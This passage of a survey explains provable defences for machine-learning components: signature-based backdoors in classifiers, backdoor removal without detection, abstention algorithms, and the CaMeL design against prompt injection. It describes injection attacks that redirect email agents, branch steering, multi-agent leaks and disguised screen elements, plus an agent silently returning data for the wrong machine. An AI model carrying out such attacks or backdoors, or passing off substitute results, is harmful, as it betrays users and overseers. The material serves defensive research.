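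This is comparable to cryptography because it relies on a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack, including one nobody has invented yet, into a way of forging signatures. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall that before cryptographers had definitions and reductions, they relied on heuristic arguments, which lasted until somebody found a new attack. They propose similar definitions for language models, in which an attacker wins by producing an answer that breaks a rule about helpfulness or harmlessness. However, they acknowledge that no algorithm can define what is correct or useful for such general systems.

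No practical model is known to have such a reduction. An ordinary image classifier has no signature or other hard problem built into its task, and gradient attacks often find damaging changes in a few dozen steps. Adding signatures would help only in some settings. A camera could sign its photographs so that a classifier could reject any altered later, but this would not stop an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera takes the picture. Signing would not stop a malware author either, because the author writes the whole app and could sign the disguised version as easily as the original.

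For some kinds of data, limiting the attacker's computing power does not protect the classifier at all. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs made of $n$ independent parts. If the classifier gets some fixed share of ordinary inputs wrong, an efficient attacker can make it fail on almost all inputs by changing roughly $\sqrt n$ parts of each.

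Coin tosses show why so few changes are enough. Suppose each input is a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses and the classifier errs only when there are more than 5,064 heads, which happens about 10% of the time. At least 99.9% of records have 4,845 heads or more, so changing at most 220 tosses in any of these, about 2%, produces an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove, without a hardness assumption, that an efficient search can also find such changes when the errors follow no visible pattern. Their theorem assumes that the parts of an input are independent, so it doesn't contradict the signed-input task, where the signature depends on the rest of the input. It also doesn't settle what happens with real images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent.

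### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn

Developers have limited computing power too. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) list four possible reasons why nobody has robust classifiers for large problems. There may be no robust classifier that a computer can run efficiently, learning one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They construct a task in which the obstacle is the computation needed to learn a robust classifier.

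The task is to distinguish truly random bit strings from strings that a generator produced from a short random seed. Suppose the seed has 100 bits and the string has 10,000. The generator can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{10{,}000}$ possible strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from every one of them in more than 4,000 places. The two classes are therefore far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist even when very large changes to the string are allowed. Anyone who knows the generator's two secret primes can also run such a classifier efficiently.

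A learner who sees only labelled examples does not have the primes. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the classifier, but an efficient learner can do little better than guess if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This is the assumption that, without the primes, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell which numbers are squares in modular arithmetic.

Bubeck and colleagues then add to each input a number that reveals the label. This makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve, but an attacker can erase the hint with a small change, leaving the learner to guess. A model can therefore score well on a test set and still have a robustness problem that the developer couldn't solve with any amount of extra data. If a developer keeps failing to make a model robust, an auditor can't conclude that a robust model is impossible, or that the developer did poor work.

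### Removing backdoors without finding them

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Alam and Saalmann compare this to washing one's hands without knowing whether they carry germs. Their simplest example is a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the client chooses a random number $s$, asks for $(x+s)+(y-s)$, repeats this with new random numbers, and takes the most common answer. Whoever planted the errors may have targeted the sum $x+y$, but cannot control which random sums the calculator receives.

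The trick extends to polynomials. To find the value of a quadratic function $f$ at a suspicious point, draw a random line through it and ask the model for the values $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ at three other evenly spaced points on the line. If all three are correct, then

$$f(\text{suspicious point}) = 3M_1-3M_2+M_3.$$

In a suitable finite number system, each of the three points is equally likely to be any point. If the model is wrong on at most a ninth of all points, the chance that at least one of the three values is wrong is at most a third. Repeating the procedure with new lines makes the most common result as reliable as the client wishes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to close-to-linear and close-to-polynomial functions on the real numbers.

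The method needs this kind of structure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* proves that if the correct answer to one input reveals nothing about the answer to any other, as with the entries in a phone book, repairing a corrupted model by querying it is no more efficient than learning again from clean data. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

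Another defence is to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor while the model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that efficient defenders exist for every efficiently learnable class of functions and for some other classes, but not for all. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly distributed inputs, defending is faster than learning the tree.

Further training and random noise give only limited protection against backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built backdoors that survive further training. They also found that adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, works if the client knows how large the attacker's changes can be, but a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Alam and Saalmann add that a supplier can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen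 one, so that every noisy copy also gets the wrong answer.

### Detection and mitigation

The calculator trick gives a correct answer without revealing whether anyone tampered with the machine. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when correcting answers is easier than detecting an attack. In their setting, an honest developer trains a model and gives it to an attacker, who returns some inputs. A detector must raise an alarm whenever the model answers these inputs badly, while a mitigator may either raise an alarm or give good answers of its own.

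For classifiers, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A developer can turn a detector into a mitigator by giving the model's answer whenever there is no alarm, and can turn a mitigator into a detector by comparing the mitigator's labels with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so when the mitigator is right, any disagreement means the model is wrong.

This comparison fails for models that generate text, because two different answers may both be good. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task whose inputs have levels of difficulty, and where every correct answer is a harder input. An attacker feeds the model its own answers until they become too hard for it. Encryption hides the level, so a detector cannot tell a hard input from an easy one. But the encryption also allows computation on an input without decrypting it, and a mitigator with some fresh examples can use this to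 answer harder inputs than the model can. If training took a million examples, the mitigator needs on the order of a thousand. Detection is impossible even with far more data than training used, if three advanced cryptographic tools are secure.

An auditor of a chatbot should score its final answers as well as its detection of attacks. A system that fails to flag most attacks but answers them safely would fail a detection test, even though it does what its users need.

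A later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compares the resources of the two sides. It proves that every learnable classification task has one of two properties:

- Some attack of size $S$ fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt S$, using inputs that look ordinary to them.
- Some defence of about size $S$ answers correctly or raises an alarm against every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt S$.

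Size here means the size of the circuit that carries out the computation. A defence of a trillion units would protect against all attackers well below a million units, including those using methods nobody has listed. The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side chooses at random among several small strategies, which requires a larger circuit. It shows that a suitable attack or defence exists, but not which of the two a given task has.

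### From constructed tasks to trained models

The signature backdoor applies most directly to real products, because a dishonest supplier could add it to any classifier. The other results mostly concern tasks or models that researchers built around a computationally hard problem. They refute general claims, such as that full access always lets an auditor determine whether a model is robust, or that more data always makes robust training possible. They don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary training.

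Computing limits seem to have done little to stop attackers of trained models, since adaptive attacks usually succeed with modest computation. It is harder to judge whether similar limits hold developers back. The lack of robust image classifiers could mean that learning them takes too much computation, but it could just as easily mean that researchers have not found the right method.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

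Nearly all of these results would lose their support if their underlying assumptions failed, and one well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), did fail in October 2026. Cook (2026) explains ETH in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. ETH held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with $n$. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted it, and a month later Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

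None of the main results above assumes ETH. The table lists what they assume instead, and who would benefit if each assumption turned out to be false.

| Result | What must be hard | Who could gain if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in any classifier | Forging digital signatures | Auditors |
| White-box backdoor in simple models | Lattice problems, or finding a planted group in a graph | Auditors |
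| Locked requests that pass a weak filter | Speeding up repeated squaring | Filters |
| Signed inputs that resist efficient attackers | Forging digital signatures | Attackers |
| Robust classifier that nobody can learn | Quadratic residuosity | Developers |
| Mitigation without detection | Breaking three advanced cryptographic tools | Detectors |

Most of these assumptions rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. The refutation shows that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, which can still be far more than polynomial time. Factoring has had algorithms of this intermediate speed for decades, and cryptographers still use it. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than $10^{10{,}000}$ variables, so it has no practical use for an attacker or an auditor.

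The closest connection is in a footnote by Garg and colleagues. Their signatures must be very short, so that replacing one counts as a small change to the input, and they suggest building them from functions that are easy to compute but take exponential time to reverse. Reversing such a function can be written as a 3-SAT problem, whose number of variables grows with the number of steps needed to compute the function. If the number of variables is proportional to the length of the function's input, the new algorithms reverse the function in less than exponential time, so it is unsuitable for these signatures. Functions that take more steps to compute remain possible.

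Less hardness would also be enough. Let $\lambda$ measure the size of the whole task, and suppose that breaking a signature with a key of $\ell$ bits takes time $2^{\sqrt{\ell}}$. With a key of only $\ell=(\log_2\lambda)^4$ bits, the attacker needs

$$2^{\sqrt{\ell}} = 2^{(\log_2\lambda)^2} = \lambda^{\log_2\lambda}$$

steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $\lambda$. The refutation of ETH does not by itself rule out signatures of this strength.

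A fast method for factoring would do much more damage, because it would reveal the primes behind both the time-lock puzzle and the generator that Bubeck and colleagues use. The proofs that rely on them would no longer hold. Newer time-lock puzzles rely on lattice problems instead, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* leaves open whether its filter theorem holds for them.

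## Guarantees that hold for any input

Cryptographic bounds cover unlisted attackers only if some mathematical problem is hard to solve. Two other approaches need neither that assumption nor a description of the attack. A developer can let the component decline to answer when its training data do not determine the answer, or can limit the effects of its answers so that a wrong one does little harm.

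### Declining to answer

A formal certificate covers only a stated perturbation set. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves an error bound that needs no such set. In its setting, a developer trains a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples from ordinary use. An attacker then takes a batch of $n$ new ordinary inputs and replaces any number of them with anything at all. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training data, the classifier and the learning algorithm. The developer sees the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer and which to refuse.

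The option to refuse is essential. Without it, an attacker who found a single input that $h$ gets wrong could fill the whole batch with copies of that input.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, relies on the fact that several classifiers may fit the training data equally well and still disagree elsewhere. It has three steps:

1. Among the classifiers that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most inputs still accepted in the batch.
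2. If it disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, refuse every input on which the two differ, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, stop and use $h$ to answer the inputs that remain.

Each round refuses more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

The remaining errors make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch, however the attacker chose the inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the developer's class of classifiers includes one that is always right. That classifier fits the training data, so the algorithm considers it in step 1. If $h$ answered more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the batch incorrectly, the correct classifier would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

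### A batch of ten apps

Suppose a malware detector receives only a score between 0 and 100 for each app, and an app is malicious exactly when its score lies in some unknown interval. In the training data, the harmless apps scored 5, 12, 20, 30, 70, 81 and 90, and the malicious ones scored 45, 50 and 55. The developer chooses the interval from 45 to 55 as $h$, but the true interval runs from 42 to 65.

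An attacker replaces five apps in a batch of ten with malware that scores 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64. The classifier $h$ would label all five harmless, but the interval from 45 to 69 fits the training data just as well and disagrees with $h$ on half the batch. With $\varepsilon$ set at 10%, the algorithm refuses every app that scores above 55 and up to 69. The other five apps score 8, 25, 48, 52 and 85, and no interval that fits the training data disagrees with $h$ on any of them. The algorithm then stops, having refused all five attacks and no ordinary apps.

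If the attacker had submitted only the malware that scored 60, in a batch with nine apps on which all the fitting intervals agree, the detector would have let it through. Some intervals would have disagreed with $h$ about that app, but one app in ten does not exceed the 10% limit.

With all five attacks in the batch, the detector would also refuse a harmless app that scored 67. Such mistakes are rare if there is enough training data, because the algorithm never refuses a training example. Ordinary inputs come from the same source, so a region with no training examples probably contains few ordinary inputs. How few depends on the variety of regions the algorithm can choose from. The VC dimension $d$ measures this variety. It is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way, and for intervals it is 2. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with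 probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs refused are both at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals with $\delta$ at 5%, the bound on wrongful refusals is 7.6% with 10,000 training examples and 0.9% with a million. With only ten examples this bound is useless, although the limit on errors still holds.

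### What abstention costs

The algorithm needs the batch before it can choose what to refuse. If the training data contained only harmless apps, a small malicious interval could lie in any gap between two of them, so classifiers that fit the data would disagree almost everywhere. A detector that refused whenever they disagreed would answer almost nothing. With the batch, the algorithm can find the gaps that contain many inputs and refuse only the inputs in those gaps. This suits an app store that reviews each day's submissions together better than a chatbot that has to reply at once, though the chatbot's developer could still use it to review earlier answers.

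An attacker can also force refusals. If the attacker replaces 30% of a batch, total refusals can reach 30% plus $\varepsilon$. The bound protects ordinary users, since at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs is refused whatever the attacker does, but not the staff who have to review the refused apps. As with randomised smoothing, a forced refusal helps the attacker if the store publishes apps that get no verdict.

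Large models need far too much data. For a network with a VC dimension of a million, a bound of 10% requires nearly seven billion labelled examples and a batch of the same size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve much on the square root in the formula for every class. They also show that if the class has no perfect classifier and its best one is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both errors and wrongful refusals below about 3.5%.

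An experiment tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 copies, each with a tiny change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that can refuse to label an image, failed on these copies because it judges each image separately. The simplified algorithm trained a second classifier to tell the batch from the training data, and it kept both errors and wrongful refusals low. However, thousands of nearly identical images are easy to notice, and an attacker who needs only one success could submit one image and stay below the limit on errors.

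### Learning from successful attacks

Some components must answer every input. Montasser and colleagues study what such a component can learn when its developer knows the perturbation set only through attacks on the component.

In the best case, the developer has a perfect attack procedure. Given a classifier and an input, it either returns a permitted change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The developer trains on each successful attack and repeats this until the procedure finds no attacks on any training example. With enough examples, the final classifier will also resist nearly all attacks on new inputs, although nobody wrote down the perturbation set. But a perfect procedure amounts to a complete verifier, which is usually too slow for large models, and someone has to build the perturbation set into it.

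A more realistic case is a component already in use, where an attacker knows the current classifier and keeps attacking it. After each successful attack, the developer learns the correct label and updates the classifier. Montasser and colleagues prove a limit on the total number of successful attacks. It holds for every attacker and every perturbation set, provided that some classifier in the class resists all the attacks. The limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner.

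Suppose the right rule is to flag every app that scores above a threshold, and there are 1,024 possible thresholds. The developer labels each app as most of the remaining thresholds would. Whenever an attack succeeds, at least half of those thresholds were wrong, and the developer discards the wrong ones. Ten successes leave only one threshold, so there cannot be an eleventh. Montasser and colleagues also prove that for any learning method, there is a perturbation set for which an attacker succeeds about five times, even if the developer has unlimited data from ordinary use.

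This guarantee covers attackers who invent new methods, but it still allows some real attacks to succeed. A bank could hardly accept ten thefts of unlimited size in exchange for safety afterwards. The developer also has to notice each successful attack, and malware that evades detection may go unnoticed for months. By the same halving argument, a network with a million 32-bit weights could suffer up to 32 million successful attacks. If a threshold can be any real number, there is no finite limit.

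Knowing something about the perturbation set helps. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* assumes that the developer knows a class of sets that includes the right one. With a perfect attack procedure, learning is then possible even for some hypothesis classes with infinite Littlestone dimension.

### An email assistant that cannot change its plan

These results assume that some classifier in a known class is always right, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. Methods that limit damage do not need this assumption. The best known is CaMeL, a design for agents that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

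Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it through a request to an email assistant. The user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so instructions hidden in the notes can redirect it. CaMeL divides the work among two language models and an ordinary program:

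- The planning model sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
- The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It cannot use any tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can open files or send email.

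Willison had proposed the division between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that, under this division, a hidden instruction can't add a step to the program but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant would then follow the correct plan and send the document to the wrong person.

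CaMeL closes this gap by tracking data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the tags and allows or blocks the call. Here the address came from the notes, so a policy could ask the user to approve the email, or block it unless the user already trusts that address.

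Let $A(q)$ be the set of all action sequences that the plan for request $q$ and the policies permit. For every possible text $t$ in the notes,

$$\text{damage}(q,t)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A(q)}\text{damage}(a).$$

If the interpreter works correctly, no text in the notes can make the assistant delete the inbox or forward other messages, because the program contains no step that does so. This holds even when the attacker completely controls what the quarantined model returns. Adaptive attackers broke most of the filters and training methods meant to stop prompt injection, but those defences relied on a model to recognise the attack.

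### Attacks that remain possible

The attacker can still influence anything that the plan and the policies leave open. The notes could name a different document, and if Bob may read that document, the policy will allow the assistant to send it. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, hidden instructions can make the summary false.

Some plans contain a choice, such as emailing the whole team if the notes mention a deadline. An attacker who adds a deadline to the notes can trigger that email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker selects among actions that the planning model wrote in advance, but one of them may be harmful.

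Asking the user for approval is a form of abstention, and attackers can exploit it in the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive many requests may start to approve them all, and that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Trusting too many addresses weakens the bound, while trusting too few produces more approval requests.

The planning model also has to write a sensible plan from a trustworthy request. If the user copies text from a web page into the request, the planning model will read any instructions hidden in that text.

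### Tasks lost and computing used

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo's simulated office and travel tasks, while the agent's task performance stayed comparable. Performance fell more in a later test by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's designers. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they gave five models 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

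Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before any model had read the data. An ordinary agent that finds an empty file can look elsewhere, but an agent under CaMeL can do this only if its plan already includes that step. In some cases, an assistant agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The main agent's program did not check for this and used the wrong data. Stronger models lost fewer tasks, perhaps because their plans account for more of these problems.

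CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. The same paper describes a filter that needs far fewer input tokens and achieves similar or better security in its tests. But those tests measured resistance to particular attacks, so they do not show that the filter can replace a guarantee that holds for any input.

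### When one agent instructs another

Agents that are each secure under CaMeL can form an insecure system. Suppose the assistant asks an email agent to send Bob a summary of the notes and includes the summary in its instructions. The email agent treats those instructions as a trusted request from its user, so its planning model reads whatever the attacker hid in the notes. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such an attack, in which the last agent sent private data to an outside address. They prove that any system of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely include tool results in their instructions to each other.

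The proposed remedy sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data. The table shows averages across the five models, with injection rates from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and task losses from the industrial tasks.

| Protection | Successful injections | Tasks lost, all five models | Tasks lost, two strongest models |
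|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| CaMeL with separate data | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14 points |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-5.5 also had no successful injections without protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might work against it. The remedy can be trusted because an attacker's text cannot reach a planning model, which would also be true for attacks outside the benchmark.

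### Moving the audit to ordinary software

CaMeL treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components" inside a secure framework, according to an article reproduced in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier, 2025). To bound damage, an auditor can assume that the quarantined model always gives the worst possible answer, rather than predict how it will respond to every text. The auditor can then check whether the interpreter tracks data correctly, whether the policies are strict enough and whether there is any other way to reach the tools.

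Simple limits can give useful bounds too. If a bank lets an assistant pay out at most \$200 a day, and staff check the payments every three days, an attacker can steal at most \$600 before staff can notice.

Ordinary software is easier to audit because its intended behaviour can be stated exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's plan against exact rules before the plan runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them, including branches that may never run. If any path lacks the approval, CaMeLoT rejects the plan and gives the planning model an example of the problem so that it can write a better plan. To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

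The software can still contain mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL comes with no proof that its tracking is sound, and identifies information that the tracking misses. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a deadline. If they don't, the interpreter skips the change and leaves the variable tagged as trusted, although its value now reveals that the notes don't mention a deadline. One such leak reveals very little. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that CaMeL can leak more over many attempts because it retries failed programs, and that their own version has the same tracking error but does not retry.

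These flaws are serious for anyone who relies on the bound, but programmers know how to find and fix this kind of mistake. Correcting the tracking rule would stop every attack that exploits the error in it, however the attacker words the text, whereas retraining a model on a successful injection doesn't guarantee that reworded versions will fail.

### When limiting damage does not help

Limits on a component's actions are of little use when the harm comes from its advice. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without sending an email or opening a file. An app may need no special permissions to tell a patient that a dangerous skin lesion is harmless. The person who reads the answer then acts on it, and no interpreter checks what they do. A developer could require a second opinion before anyone relies on the answer, but the bound would then depend on the accuracy of the doctor or model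 that gives it.

The bound is also weak when a task needs broad permissions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read today's messages and do whatever they request. The actions depend on untrusted text, so the planning model can't choose them in advance. The developer can either refuse such tasks or allow so many actions that the worst permitted one is very harmful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this trade-off and whose designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

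Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a more severe version of the same problem. A policy can distinguish sending an email from deleting a file, but a mouse click may do either, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

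Even then, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, since many plans include a step for closing such notices. The agent would click on it and arrive at the attacker's website without departing from its plan. Foerster and colleagues tested defences that compare the screen with the page's underlying code or ask a second model to check each click. The researchers expect any defence against such deception to work only some of the time, because it would again depend on a model to interpret the page.
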